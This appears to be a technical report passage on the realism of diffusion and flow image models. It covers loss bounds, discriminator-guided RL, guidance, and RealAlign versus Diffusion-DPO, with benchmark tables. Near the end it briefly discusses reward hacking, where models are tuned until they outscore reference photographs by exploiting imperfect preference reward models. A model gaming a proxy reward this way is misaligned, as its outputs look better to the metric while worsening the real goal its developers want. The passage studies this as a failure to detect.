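Here W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the model's outputs must be moved to turn them into the data. The error in this bound is an average over the blends, and the loss controls that average. *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* gives a similar bound with a single constant for a whole class of networks.

However, a small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee that every property is preserved. In the bell-curve example with τ = 0.01, W₂ is only 0.007, even though r has fallen from 95% to 76%. As τ shrinks further, W₂ and the average of r both go to zero. The outputs are then almost exactly where they should be, but r is so sensitive that even these tiny errors reduce it sharply.

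*A Sharp Convergence Theory for The Probability Flow ODEs of Diffusion Models* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, a score error that makes a deterministic sampler round every output down to a multiple of some small number, the grid spacing. A finer grid makes the error as small as one likes, and no output moves by more than the grid spacing. But every output lies on the grid, where a bell curve has zero probability, so checking whether samples lie on the grid would perfectly separate the sampler's outputs from bell-curve samples.

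Samplers that add fresh noise at every step avoid this failure. Li and colleagues explain that, with these samplers, a small score error guarantees a small total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, so it limits the gap in every property scored from 0 to 1, however sensitive. *O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions* (2024) proves such a guarantee for DDPM, a standard stochastic sampler. Proposition 3.1 is therefore a result about deterministic samplers, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their construction extends to stochastic ones. They add that researchers have also found sizeable gaps between training and generation with stochastic samplers.

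### Why hands and faces are hard

Proposition 3.2 gives a guarantee for deterministic samplers, but a weak one. Start two paths from the same noise, one following the learned velocity v and the other following v*. Suppose that v is never wrong by more than ε (here a plain distance, not a squared one) and that v* changes by at most L_v per unit of distance. The gap between the paths then grows at a rate of at most ε plus L_v times the current gap. Solving this gives a final gap of at most ε(e^{L_v} − 1)/L_v. If r changes by at most L_r per unit of distance, it follows that

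|E_p[r] − E_q[r]| ≤ ε · L_r · (e^{L_v} − 1)/L_v.

The last factor, which measures how much errors compound, is 1.7 when L_v is 1 and about 29 when L_v is 5. The proposition's condition is hard to meet because ε is the largest velocity error anywhere, including regions with no training data. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also prove a version in which ε is the average error along the model's own path. The matching loss controls neither quantity directly, because it averages the error over the blends.

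L_r measures how sensitive the property is to small changes in the image. To keep the gap in r below δ, the velocity error must be around δ/L_r or less, so a more sensitive property requires a more accurate model. Whether a hand or an animal's face looks well formed can depend on a few pixels along an edge, which makes L_r very large.

A rough calculation shows how poorly squared distance matches what people notice. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels with colour values from 0 to 1, an extra finger that covers 400 pixels and changes each colour value there by 0.3 gives a squared distance of 108 from the original. Brightening the whole image by 0.05, which few people would mind, gives a squared distance of 492, more than four times as large.

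Many image models work on a compressed version of the image instead of pixels, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues expect the same problem in any representation that isn't aligned with the property of interest. They also show that shifts on the order of ε·L_r can actually occur. Even when the noise and the data follow the same standard bell curve, some velocity error no larger than ε shifts the average of some property by at least half of ε·L_r, provided ε·L_r is below 1.

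Training also slows when the error is already small. Each training example has one particular x − z as its target, although the correct prediction is an average over many. As v approaches v*, the gradient's signal therefore shrinks, but the noise from the choice of example doesn't. Sharp properties require v to be close to v*, where the signal is weakest. Larger batches or smaller learning rates can average out more of the noise, so the obstacle is practical rather than absolute.

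Lin and Yang (2024), in *Diffusion Model with Perceptual Loss*, blamed the squared-error loss for unrealistic images. Developers usually mask the problem with guidance, a sampling method that exaggerates the effect of the prompt at each step. Lin and Yang instead trained a model with a loss that compares images by a network's internal features, and got much more realistic samples without guidance. They used neither reinforcement learning nor preference labels, which suggests that changing the loss can improve realism on its own.

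### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning scores finished images that the model itself produces, so it has no mismatch between training and generation. It also optimizes the reward directly. If a sixth finger sharply lowers the reward, training strongly discourages it, even if the finger covers few pixels.

It comes with a guarantee as well. A model π falls short of the best possible value of the preference fine-tuning objective by exactly β KL(π‖t). Suppose the reward is such that the target t is the data distribution q. A standard inequality, Pinsker's, then gives

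|E_π[r] − E_q[r]| ≤ √(shortfall / (2β))

for every property r between 0 and 1, with no L_r in the bound. Beltran-Velez and colleagues regard this bound as generally loose in practice. It also requires the right reward, log(q/p), which nobody has exactly.

This may explain why training on human preferences fixes flaws in generated images. Judges see the model's finished images, and they penalize a malformed hand heavily even though it takes up little of the picture. Their labels can therefore measure error better, and on better-chosen examples.

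### Two attempts to copy a tuned model

If the loss is the bottleneck, a model trained with it should fall short even when its training data clearly contain the desired property. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested this by distillation, training a student model on a teacher's outputs.

The first teacher was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, tuned by reinforcement learning to score highly on ImageReward. The student was another copy of the same model, trained on the teacher's images with the ordinary score-matching loss. It used the same prompts as the teacher, about 8,000 of them, and got a new batch of 4,096 images after every ten passes over the old one. Training stopped after about 9,000 steps, when the student's ImageReward score had not improved for five checks in a row. By then the student had trained on roughly 50 times as many prompt-image pairs as the teacher had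 during its tuning, but it still scored well below the teacher. The same gap appeared on the training prompts, so the student wasn't just failing to generalise to new ones.

The second test concerns fit to data more directly. The teacher was an image model called REPA, tuned with a reward from a discriminator that compared its images with real photographs. The student started from the untuned REPA and learned from the teacher's images by flow matching. This time the researchers didn't stop early, and trained the student for 900,000 steps on about 52 million images. That is 150 times as many images as the teacher's tuning used, and 40 times as many as there are in ImageNet, the photograph collection the original model was trained on. The run took about 4,050 GPU-hours.

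They measured the result with Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of features in generated and real images. With all four sets of features they tried, the student quickly improved on the untuned model, then levelled off well short of the teacher. Other learning rates and schedules for refreshing the images gave similar or worse results.

In both tests, the student had the same network design as the teacher, so the design could represent what the teacher did. The teacher had made the images, so they contained the property too. The likely bottleneck is therefore the loss or the way training minimises it. The REPA test is stronger evidence for this, because a teacher tuned on ImageReward may have picked up quirks that raise the score without making its images more realistic. A student could fail to learn those quirks without losing any realism.

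### Other explanations

The REPA student's early progress complicates the argument. The original model learned from real photographs by flow matching, with an extra term to align its internal features with those of a pretrained network. The student then learned from the teacher's images by flow matching without that term, and ended up closer to the real photographs than the original was. So the same kind of loss gave a better fit when the training images changed. The teacher's images may be easier to learn from, perhaps because they vary less than photographs, or the extra training may have helped by itself. Training another student on real photographs for 900,000 steps would help distinguish between these explanations.

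Extra fingers may also come from the way networks fill gaps between groups of similar images. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) describes a diffusion model trained only on clean photographs of people opening and closing their hands against a white background. The model still produced hands with extra fingers. The paper's explanation is that the model interpolates between separate clusters of training images and so generates images that belong to none of them. This is consistent with a bottleneck in the loss, but it attributes more of the error to the network. The correct score changes abruptly between two clusters, and a network that has learned a smoother version will send some sampling paths into the gap.

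Neither distillation test shows whether drift or the measure of distance matters more, because reinforcement learning changes both at once. Beltran-Velez and colleagues got their worst results from a discriminator without pretrained features, even though the tuned model was still learning from its own samples. They conclude that much of the benefit may come from the measure of distance, specifically the features the reward uses to compare images, and less from training on the model's own output.

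## A discriminator used as the reward for image models

Beltran-Velez and colleagues improve image models with Discriminator-Guided RL (DRL), which uses a discriminator's logit as the reward and no human judgements. If a model improved this way also scores better with judges, some of the gain usually credited to preferences was available without them.

They tested DRL on four models. Each was trained on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and generates a 256-by-256-pixel image of a given class, such as "zebra". SiT works on a compressed version of the image, and JiT works directly on pixels. REPA uses SiT's network, with internal features aligned to those of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled photographs. RAE generates DINOv2 features and decodes them into an image. Here, "base model" means one of these four as its developers released it, and "repaired model" means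 the same model after DRL.

### From photographs to a reward

DRL's discriminator is a small classifier, called a head, that works from the DINOv2 features φ(x) of each image x, together with the image's class. The head is linear, so its logit for an image of class y is

w_y · φ(x) + b_y,

a weighted sum of the features with separate weights for each class. DINOv2 itself stays fixed. Training lasts up to 10,000 steps and stops early if performance on held-out images no longer improves.

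The researchers then freeze the head and use its logit as the reward. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the discriminator and the generator keep training against each other, which is known to be unstable. A frozen reward avoids that instability, but it becomes less reliable as tuning produces images unlike those the discriminator was trained on.

The gain depends heavily on which features the discriminator uses. Tuning REPA with DINOv2-Large features reduced its FID from 6.43 to 2.14, while features from Inception, the classification network that defines FID, reduced it only to 5.68. Beltran-Velez and colleagues suspect that a network trained only to name objects doesn't represent visual quality in a way that a linear head can use. Tuning with any of the other five feature networks they tried improved every distance they measured. Adding layers to the head made little difference,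 and training DINOv2's weights along with the head gave worse results at unit weight.

A classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting traces that no viewer would notice, which may be why the discriminator with no pretrained features did worst despite its 95% accuracy. Rewarding the model for removing such traces wouldn't necessarily fix a malformed face. DINOv2's features help the discriminator detect the differences that matter, but they were learned from a far larger collection of images than ImageNet. So although the reward needs no preference labels, it uses information from outside the image model's own training data.

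### Adjoint matching

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the reinforcement learning method that DRL uses to tune the image model. The reward scores only the finished image, and its gradient gives the small change to that image that would raise the score fastest. Adjoint matching carries this gradient backwards along the path that produced the image. The result, g(s), is the direction to shift the unfinished image at time s to increase the final reward. When s is 1, g is the gradient of the reward times a weight λ.

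The tuned model's velocity then learns by regression towards

v_base + [(1 − s)/s] · g(s),

where v_base is the base model's velocity. This is a squared-error loss on velocities, like flow matching. But the paths come from the model being tuned, and the targets come from the reward.

The factor (1 − s)/s comes from the noise added during training. Ideally, the KL penalty would compare only the finished images of the tuned and base models, but flow models don't give reliable probabilities for these. Researchers therefore penalise the divergence between whole paths from noise to image. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that this normally biases the result, because the starting noise partly determines the image. If the sampler added no further noise, the starting noise would determine the image completely and tuning would have no effect.

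Their solution is a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much noise early in the path that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting noise. The optimum is then exactly p(x) exp(λr(x))/Z, the usual reweighting of the base model. After training, the model can use its ordinary deterministic sampler again.

This schedule is hard to simulate because the noise grows without limit as s approaches 0. Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed a numerical scheme that handles the early steps better. With 50 sampling steps, JiT's reward barely rose under the standard scheme, but under the new one it rose as much as with 100 steps.

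DRL runs adjoint matching for 3,000 steps. For SiT or REPA, this takes about 190 GPU-hours for each value of λ, plus 24 to 48 for the discriminator. REPA's original training took 1,646 GPU-hours, so a single run uses fairly little compute by comparison, but trying five values of λ would take more than half as many GPU-hours as training the model.

### The weight λ and the gradient penalty

The weight λ is the inverse of β, so λ = 1 is the unit weight, at which the optimum matches the data in the chosen features. At λ = 10, the default for most of the experiments, the optimum is proportional to p × (q/p)¹⁰, which greatly exaggerates the differences between the data and the starting model p.

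Suppose 45% of the base model's images and 50% of the photographs are vivid. With a perfect discriminator, the target has 50% vivid images at λ = 1 but 86% at λ = 10. The larger λ would turn the base model's slight shortage of vivid images into a large excess, and someone who saw only the result might mistake that excess for a learned taste.

The trained models don't seem to overshoot nearly this much. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried λ values of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and the distance to the data in DINOv2's features usually kept falling until λ reached 5 or 10. Training probably stops well short of the optimum. FID was generally best at smaller values, so by that measure the default does overshoot.

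Large values of λ also need a gradient penalty, known as R1, in the discriminator's training. The penalty grows with the squared gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the pixels of real photographs, so it favours a smoother reward. Without it, the model at λ = 10 collapsed onto a narrow range of high-reward images. With a small penalty, training at λ = 10 was stable and the fit was better than at λ = 1 without a penalty, but at λ = 1 every penalty tested made the fit worse. A smoother reward probably also weakens the effect of any given λ, which would be another reason the overshoot is smaller than the formula suggests.

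Larger values of λ can make individual images more realistic but reduce variety. For SiT, measured with DINOv2 features, precision (the share of generated images that lie close to real ones) rose from 47% to 56% at λ = 1 and to 73% at λ = 10. Recall (the share of real images that lie close to generated ones) barely changed at λ = 1 but fell from 62% to 51% at λ = 10. Coverage, a related measure that is less sensitive to outliers among the generated images, still improved at λ = 10. In the researchers' main comparison, coverage dropped at λ = 20, and by λ = 40 the model had overfitted to the reward.

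### Fit to the data, with and without guidance

DRL reduced SiT's FID from 9.38 to 2.62. It also reduced the Fréchet distance in the features of DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, from 88.2 to 19.3. These results come from two different tuned models, because the researchers chose the best λ for each distance, which was 1 for FID and 20 for the DINOv3 distance. Even at λ = 1, the DINOv3 distance is 43.8, about half the base model's.

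They measured each of the four models with four sets of features, which gives 16 comparisons. The best λ improved all 16, and λ = 1 improved all but RAE's FID, which rose from 1.31 to 1.38. They chose the best λ by the same distance they reported, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. But distances to validation photographs, which they didn't use to choose λ, showed the same pattern.

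All these results are for models without classifier-free guidance, which people normally use when they generate images. A network that supports guidance can predict a velocity for an image of the requested class, v_class, and one for an image of no particular class, v_none. At each step, the sampler combines them as

v_none + w (v_class − v_none).

Setting w to 1 gives ordinary sampling, and larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes the class. Guidance also involves a density ratio. Since velocities and scores can be converted into each other, the guided velocity at each noise level corresponds to p(x | class) multiplied by [p(x | class)/p(x)]^(w − 1), which favours clear examples of the class over ambiguous ones. Guidance needs no preference labels or further training, but it reduces variety and takes more computation per image.

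The table gives Fréchet distances to the training photographs. The guided columns use the best guidance setting for each entry, and the repaired columns use the best λ unless labeled otherwise.

| Model and features | Base | Repaired, λ = 1 | Repaired | Base, guided | Repaired, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT, Inception (FID) | 9.38 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 1.50 | 1.78 |
| SiT, DINOv3 | 88.2 | 43.8 | 19.3 | 21.6 | 16.4 |
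| REPA, Inception (FID) | 6.48 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| REPA, DINOv3 | 63.9 | 29.4 | 15.6 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| JiT, Inception (FID) | 7.16 | 3.72 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 1.87 |
| JiT, DINOv3 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 11.3 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| RAE, Inception (FID) | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| RAE, DINOv3 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Guidance alone lowers SiT's FID to 1.50, which is better than DRL achieves, and lowers its DINOv3 distance almost to the level DRL reaches. When both the base and repaired models use guidance, DRL still improves the results in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but usually by much less. The other two, the FIDs of SiT and REPA, get worse.

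The gains may be smaller because guidance already removes much of the misfit that DRL corrects. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also attribute the smaller gains to the training method. DRL tunes only v_class, so guidance then combines a tuned velocity with an untuned one. Both explanations could be true.

Guidance and reinforcement learning also have overlapping effects in text-to-image models. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that combined PickScore with a second model's estimate of how well the image matched the prompt. The gap between guided and unguided models was very large before tuning but narrowed as tuning went on. With guidance from the start, the sample images looked far better before tuning, and tuning mainly added a little background detail.

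This last observation comes from looking at samples, but it suggests that the starting model strongly affects how much preference fine-tuning appears to achieve. Researchers who start from an unguided model may credit preferences with an improvement that guidance can make without them. But guidance does more than repair images, since McAllister and colleagues also found that it gives them a characteristic high-contrast look.

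### Preference scores without preference training

Beltran-Velez and colleagues also scored the repaired models with ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and Aesthetics v2.5, four preference reward models that DRL had never used. They generated 50,000 images from each model. When a reward model needed a prompt, they used "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

At λ = 10, repair raised all four scores for all four models, with and without guidance. The researchers chart these gains in standard deviations of the base model's scores, and SiT and REPA gain the most. They also list the raw scores. Without guidance, SiT's HPSv2 score rose from 0.197 to 0.224, its PickScore from 19.14 to 20.09 and its Aesthetics score from 3.15 to 3.36. The ImageReward scores were:

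| Model | Base | Repaired | Base, guided | Repaired, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | −1.252 | −0.486 | −0.584 | −0.309 |
| REPA | −1.187 | −0.562 | −0.622 | −0.415 |
| JiT | −1.159 | −0.804 | −0.723 | −0.551 |
| RAE | −0.933 | −0.764 | −0.583 | −0.488 |

These scores imply that SiT gains 0.766 from repair without guidance but only 0.275 with it, or 36% as much. The proportion is 33% for REPA, 48% for JiT and 56% for RAE. Repair alone beats guidance alone in only two of the 16 combinations of model and reward, SiT with ImageReward and REPA with ImageReward.

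Preference reward models gave higher scores to images that fit the data better. But better fit doesn't explain the whole gain, because the scores generally kept rising until λ reached 20, while the fit was usually best at 5 or 10. A preference reward model scores one image at a time, so it rewards an image model for producing clean, typical pictures more often and doesn't penalise it for losing variety.

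The RAE results also show that a better fit to the data does not always raise preference scores. RAE fitted the data best to begin with, and small values of λ slightly lowered its preference scores. The drop, though small, is what one would expect if judges liked some of the base model's remaining differences from the photographs.

### Preference training from two starting points

In the repair-then-preference experiment, the researchers trained each base model and its repaired version (from λ = 10) on ImageReward, with preference weights of 1, 10 and 40. They trained for 5,000 steps because the runs from the base models hadn't quite converged after 3,000.

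They then scored the results with HPSv2, which hadn't taken part in the training, and measured five properties of the images that strong preference training tends to distort:

- Brightness is the average luminance of the pixels.
- Saturation is the difference between a pixel's strongest and weakest colour channels, divided by the strongest.
- Contrast is the standard deviation of luminance within an image.
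- Colourfulness combines the average size and spread of the differences between opposing colours, red against green and yellow against blue.
- Whiteness is the average value of each pixel's weakest colour channel, which is high when pixels are close to white.

They averaged each property over 3,000 images, three per class, and used the same starting noise for every model. They took reference values from photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

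Models that started from a repaired version had a higher frontier (the best HPSv2 score available at each level of drift) on all five properties. The pattern also held with guidance, and when ImageReward or Aesthetics v2.5 scored the images.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues conclude that when preference training starts from a base model, one reward has to both repair faults and add preferences. A low preference weight leaves faults in place, while a high weight also pushes the model towards anything else the reward model scores highly, such as brighter pictures.

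Suppose, for example, that a reward model gives an image 1 point for being sound and, through some quirk, half a point for being bright. The base model's images are 80% sound and 50% bright. Making 98% of them sound requires a preference weight of about 2.5, which also raises the share of bright images to 78%. If a discriminator has already made 98% of the images sound, preference training can use a much lower weight and raise the share of bright images much less.

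The sample images fit this explanation. At a low preference weight, the base JiT model still drew a dog with a malformed face, the base REPA model drew a scorpion with a shell-like body, and the base SiT model drew a bus with a distorted chassis. Higher weights corrected some of these faults, especially for JiT and REPA, but made the pictures noticeably brighter and whiter. The repaired models produced coherent, naturally coloured pictures at all three weights.

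### What the frontier can establish

The better evidence that preference training repairs faults as well as adding taste is that higher preference weights visibly corrected malformed objects in the base models' pictures, though this comes from a small number of sample images. A higher frontier doesn't show this by itself, because DRL raises HPSv2 scores on its own. The models repaired with DRL would therefore start with an advantage even if preference training added only taste.

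A more systematic test could compare the frozen discriminator's average logit on the base model's images before and after preference training. This would show whether that training had made the images more like photographs in DINOv2's features. The repaired models also had 3,000 more training steps in total, so it would help to compare them with base models given the same amount of extra training with a different reward.

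We can't calculate precisely what fraction of the preference-tuned gain repair achieves on its own, because Beltran-Velez and colleagues show the scores after preference training only as points on charts. A researcher could estimate the fraction by scoring the ImageNet photographs with HPSv2, since a model with a perfect fit would get the same average score as the photographs. That average minus the base model's score is the part of the gain due to repair, if repair is counted first.

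However, photographs may not score especially well. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that existing reward models gave low scores to many high-quality reference images. The paper treats it as a possible sign of reward hacking when generated images start to outscore the references on average. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect substitute for the real goal in a way that makes performance on the real goal worse. If photographs score below the tuned models' images, part of the gain must be taste or reward hacking rather than repair.

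We also can't use HPSv2 to determine how much of the gain is taste. It rewards realism as well as attractive pictures, so the whole difference between the two frontiers could be a difference in realism. Beltran-Velez and colleagues argue that DRL leaves preference training free to handle subjective preferences. The experiment is consistent with this, but nobody measured those preferences separately or had human judges compare the images.

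The repaired models in this experiment also used λ = 10, although λ = 1 is the setting that targets the data. Some of their advantage may therefore come from producing images that are more typical than the photographs. Repeating the experiment with the λ = 1 models would give a cleaner estimate of the gain from better fit.

The results also may not apply to the image models that most people use. ImageNet models take a class name rather than a detailed request, and without guidance they have unusually large faults to repair. Developers of text-to-image models often start preference training with a model already fine-tuned on carefully selected pictures, so repair probably accounts for a smaller share of the gain.

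Preference training can make a stronger model's images less realistic. Mao and colleagues had people compare the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3 with a version tuned to raise PickScore. The tuned version did better on aesthetics but worse on image quality, so the faults the tuning introduced mattered more to these judges than any faults it fixed.

The same researchers also tried a reward similar to DRL's, using a classification head on frozen DINOv2 features. Unlike in DRL, they kept updating the head as the image model changed. In human comparisons of aesthetics, the tuned model beat the original 72.4% of the time. This suggests that a discriminator can improve text-to-image models in ways that people notice, and not only raise reward-model scores. But the "real" examples were images generated by another model, Qwen-Image, so the discriminator rewarded similarity to Qwen-Image's output,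 including whatever taste its developers had given it. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement photographs alone could have produced.

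## Photographs in place of human preference labels

If training on photographs produced the same gain as training on people's choices between generated pictures, much of that gain might come from better fit to data. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, using a method called RealAlign. With 512 photographs, RealAlign matched or beat a standard method trained on 851,000 human choices. But human taste still influenced which photographs they selected.

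### What the human choices achieved

The standard method, Diffusion-DPO, adapts DPO to diffusion models by replacing output probabilities with denoising errors. It adds noise to an image x, and both the model under training and a frozen copy of the base model predict that noise. Let d(x) be the amount by which the trained model's squared error is lower than the base model's. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

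−log σ(βT[d(w) − d(l)]),

where T is the number of noise levels. Training therefore improves the model's denoising of winners more than its denoising of losers. As in ordinary training, the model doesn't learn from its own half-finished pictures.

The usual training data come from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between generated images. According to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), the developers of Diffusion-DPO used more than 851,000 of these comparisons to tune Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used open model. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), the tuned model's images outscored SDXL's about 73% of the time on PickScore and HPSv2 and 68% of the time on ImageReward, but only 51% of the time on a predictor of aesthetic appeal. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization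 for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) shows the same pattern in average scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with ImageReward rising from 0.51 to 0.76 and the aesthetic score staying at 5.99.

So training SDXL on human choices barely improved what the aesthetic predictor measures. A better match between picture and prompt probably explains part of the gain, because the CLIP score, which measures that match, also rose. Some of that improvement could be a repair of the model's fit to its original training data, since the captions there usually described their pictures.

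### How RealAlign uses photographs

Chen and colleagues object that both images in a Pick-a-Pic pair are generated, so even the winner can have obvious faults. The label shows only that people liked the other image less. Their two-stage method doesn't require anyone to compare images.

Stage 1 moves the model towards photographs. It uses a loss called Diffusion-DRO, from Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*. Each training step takes a photograph with added noise, y, and a half-finished image, x, generated by a recent frozen copy of the model. Apart from a threshold that stops training on examples the model already separates well, the loss is

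‖ε − ε_φ(y)‖² − ‖ε_θ(x) − ε_φ(x)‖².

Here ε is the noise added to the photograph, ε_φ is the prediction of the model being trained, and ε_θ is the prediction of the frozen copy. The first term alone would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on photographs. The second term lowers the loss when the model's predictions on its own images differ from the frozen copy's. Just after an update of the frozen copy, the two models are identical and the second term has no gradient, so training starts as imitation of the photographs. The second term then amplifies the changes that this imitation has begun.

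Stage 2 applies Diffusion-DPO to pairs that Chen and colleagues constructed automatically. One network finds the most eye-catching regions of a photograph, and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaints them using the photograph's caption. The original photograph is the winner and the repainted copy is the loser. Since the background and layout stay the same, the two images differ mainly in the repainted regions, where faults are likely. Preparing the data takes about 52 hours on one graphics card.

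The repainting doesn't seem to matter much. Chen and colleagues also generated the whole losing image from the caption with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the scores barely changed. That variant resembles SPIN-Diffusion, which uses images from earlier versions of the model as losers.

### 512 pairs against 851,000

Chen and colleagues tested RealAlign on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD-3.5-M). The table shows each model's average scores on the main prompt set. DeQA is a model that estimates an image's technical quality, and HPSv3 is a newer version of HPSv2.

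| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| with Diffusion-DPO | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
| with RealAlign | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| SD-3.5-M | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 | 5.44 |
| with Diffusion-DPO | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 | 5.44 |
| with RealAlign | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 | 5.55 |

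RealAlign did at least as well as Diffusion-DPO on every score in the table. Its lead on HPSv3 may be inflated, though, because the photographs came from HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3. That dataset includes comparisons between real photographs and generated images (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *HPSv3*), so the reward model may give higher scores to images that share features with these particular photographs. On SD-3.5-M, RealAlign's HPSv3 gain was 3.6 times Diffusion-DPO's, but its ImageReward gain was only 1.6 times as large. ImageReward is probably the fairer comparison, since it was not used to choose the photographs.

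People also preferred RealAlign's images. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, 18 participants compared images from versions of SD-3.5-M on 60 prompts, and RealAlign won a prompt if most participants chose its image. It won on 63% of prompts against the untuned model and lost on 20%, with ties on the rest. Against Diffusion-DPO, it won on 57% and lost on 33%.

The participants' choices suggest that the model improved at more than photographs. RealAlign beat the untuned model on 11 of the 15 anime prompts and 11 of the 15 concept-art prompts. The overall result implies that it won on only about 16 of the 30 photo and painting prompts, though with so few prompts this difference could be chance. Chen and colleagues argue that professional photographs also teach composition and visual appeal, which apply to drawings too. If so, the model learned some of the photographers' taste as well as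 realism.

### Selection puts preferences into the data

Taste influenced the choice of RealAlign's photographs at several points. Ma and colleagues gathered high-quality photographs from the internet and kept those with the top 10% of aesthetic scores in each category. Chen and colleagues started with 25,096 of HPDv3's real images and kept the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness. They then kept only the pairs in which PickScore rated the photograph clearly above its repainted copy, which left 4,041. From these, they took the 512 whose photographs had the highest PickScores. The card for the *RealAlign Preference Dataset* also lists a filter that removes anime.

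PickScore was trained on human choices in Pick-a-Pic, so ranking photographs by PickScore uses those choices indirectly. All the candidates in the final ranking were real images with no generation faults, so a higher score had to come from something else, such as a more appealing picture or a closer match to the caption.

The KL divergence of the selected photographs from the original ones measures how far selection moves the target. If a filter keeps a fraction f of the photographs, each one it keeps becomes 1/f times as probable as before. The log density ratio is then log(1/f) for every kept photograph, so the KL divergence is also log(1/f).

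Using PickScore to select 512 of 4,041 photographs moves the training target by 2.1 nats. The colourfulness filter adds 0.9 nats, and the earlier aesthetic filter had already moved the target by 2.3. A model trained on the photographs may move much less than the target. But a method that imitated the selected set perfectly would give the model all of the preference introduced by the filtering, even though nobody labelled a pair for it.

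Stable Diffusion's original training data were also much broader than professional photography, so even without these filters, moving the model towards professional photographs would partly change the target rather than improve the fit to that data.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of their three filters by removing them. The table shows gains over untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, including results from each stage alone and from two other sources of reference images. They didn't report ImageReward scores for the stages alone.

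| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | +0.38 | +0.17 | +0.82 | +0.08 |
| Stage 1 alone | +0.22 | – | +0.85 | +0.05 |
| Stage 2 alone | +0.09 | – | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| Both stages, photographs without the three filters | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.93 | +0.24 |
| Both stages, selected photographs | +0.39 | +0.22 | +1.35 | +0.26 |
| Both stages, Pick-a-Pic images | +0.61 | +0.51 | +1.87 | −0.02 |
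| Both stages, popular AI images | +0.92 | +0.58 | +2.69 | +0.31 |

Without the three filters, RealAlign kept 92% of its DeQA gain but only 27% of its ImageReward gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend critically on curation, which seems right for image quality but much less so for ImageReward. Restoring only the PickScore ranking raised the ImageReward gain from 0.06 to 0.16, so selection by one preference reward model also improved the score from another.

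Wu and colleagues were more careful about this problem in their own experiments with Diffusion-DRO. They used HPSv2 to choose 500 images from Pick-a-Pic, then left HPSv2 out of the evaluation because selection could leak information about the score into the training data. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same 500 images with ordinary supervised training. Diffusion-DRO's images scored higher on ImageReward than the untuned model's 89% of the time, but higher than the supervised model's only 58%.

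Diffusion-DRO outscored Diffusion-DPO 84% of the time by the same measure. This suggests that imitating 500 well-chosen images raised ImageReward more than training on Pick-a-Pic's full set of labelled pairs. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on the 500 images before running Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-DRO won only 56% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach preferences if a preference reward model has chosen the examples.

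Selection also helps to explain why RealAlign improved models that already had preference training. Chen and colleagues applied it after Diffusion-DPO and after Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and all the models' scores rose. As the worked example showed, training a preference-tuned model to match its original data should remove the taste it had learned. But RealAlign's photographs had high PickScores, so moving the models towards them didn't have to lower their preference scores.

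### Preference scores and image quality can move separately

Replacing RealAlign's photographs with generated images raised the scores. If all of the gain came from greater realism, they should have fallen. The best results came from popular AI-generated images on Civitai, an image-sharing site. With these as the preferred images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 8.67 on HPSv3, compared with 7.33 with photographs.

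The site's users had in effect voted for these images, so the images probably carried more information about preferences than the photographs did. Stable Diffusion may also learn more easily from generated images, as the distillation experiment with REPA suggested. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier preference reward models learned mainly from images made by diffusion models, which may have biased them towards the look of such images. But HPSv3 learned from comparisons with photographs, and it also gave the Civitai version the highest score.

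Training with Pick-a-Pic images as the preferred examples separated preference scores from image quality more clearly. ImageReward rose by 0.51, more than twice the gain from photographs, while DeQA fell by 0.02. A drop that small may mean nothing, but quality didn't improve along with preference, possibly because many of the winning images in Pick-a-Pic have visible faults.

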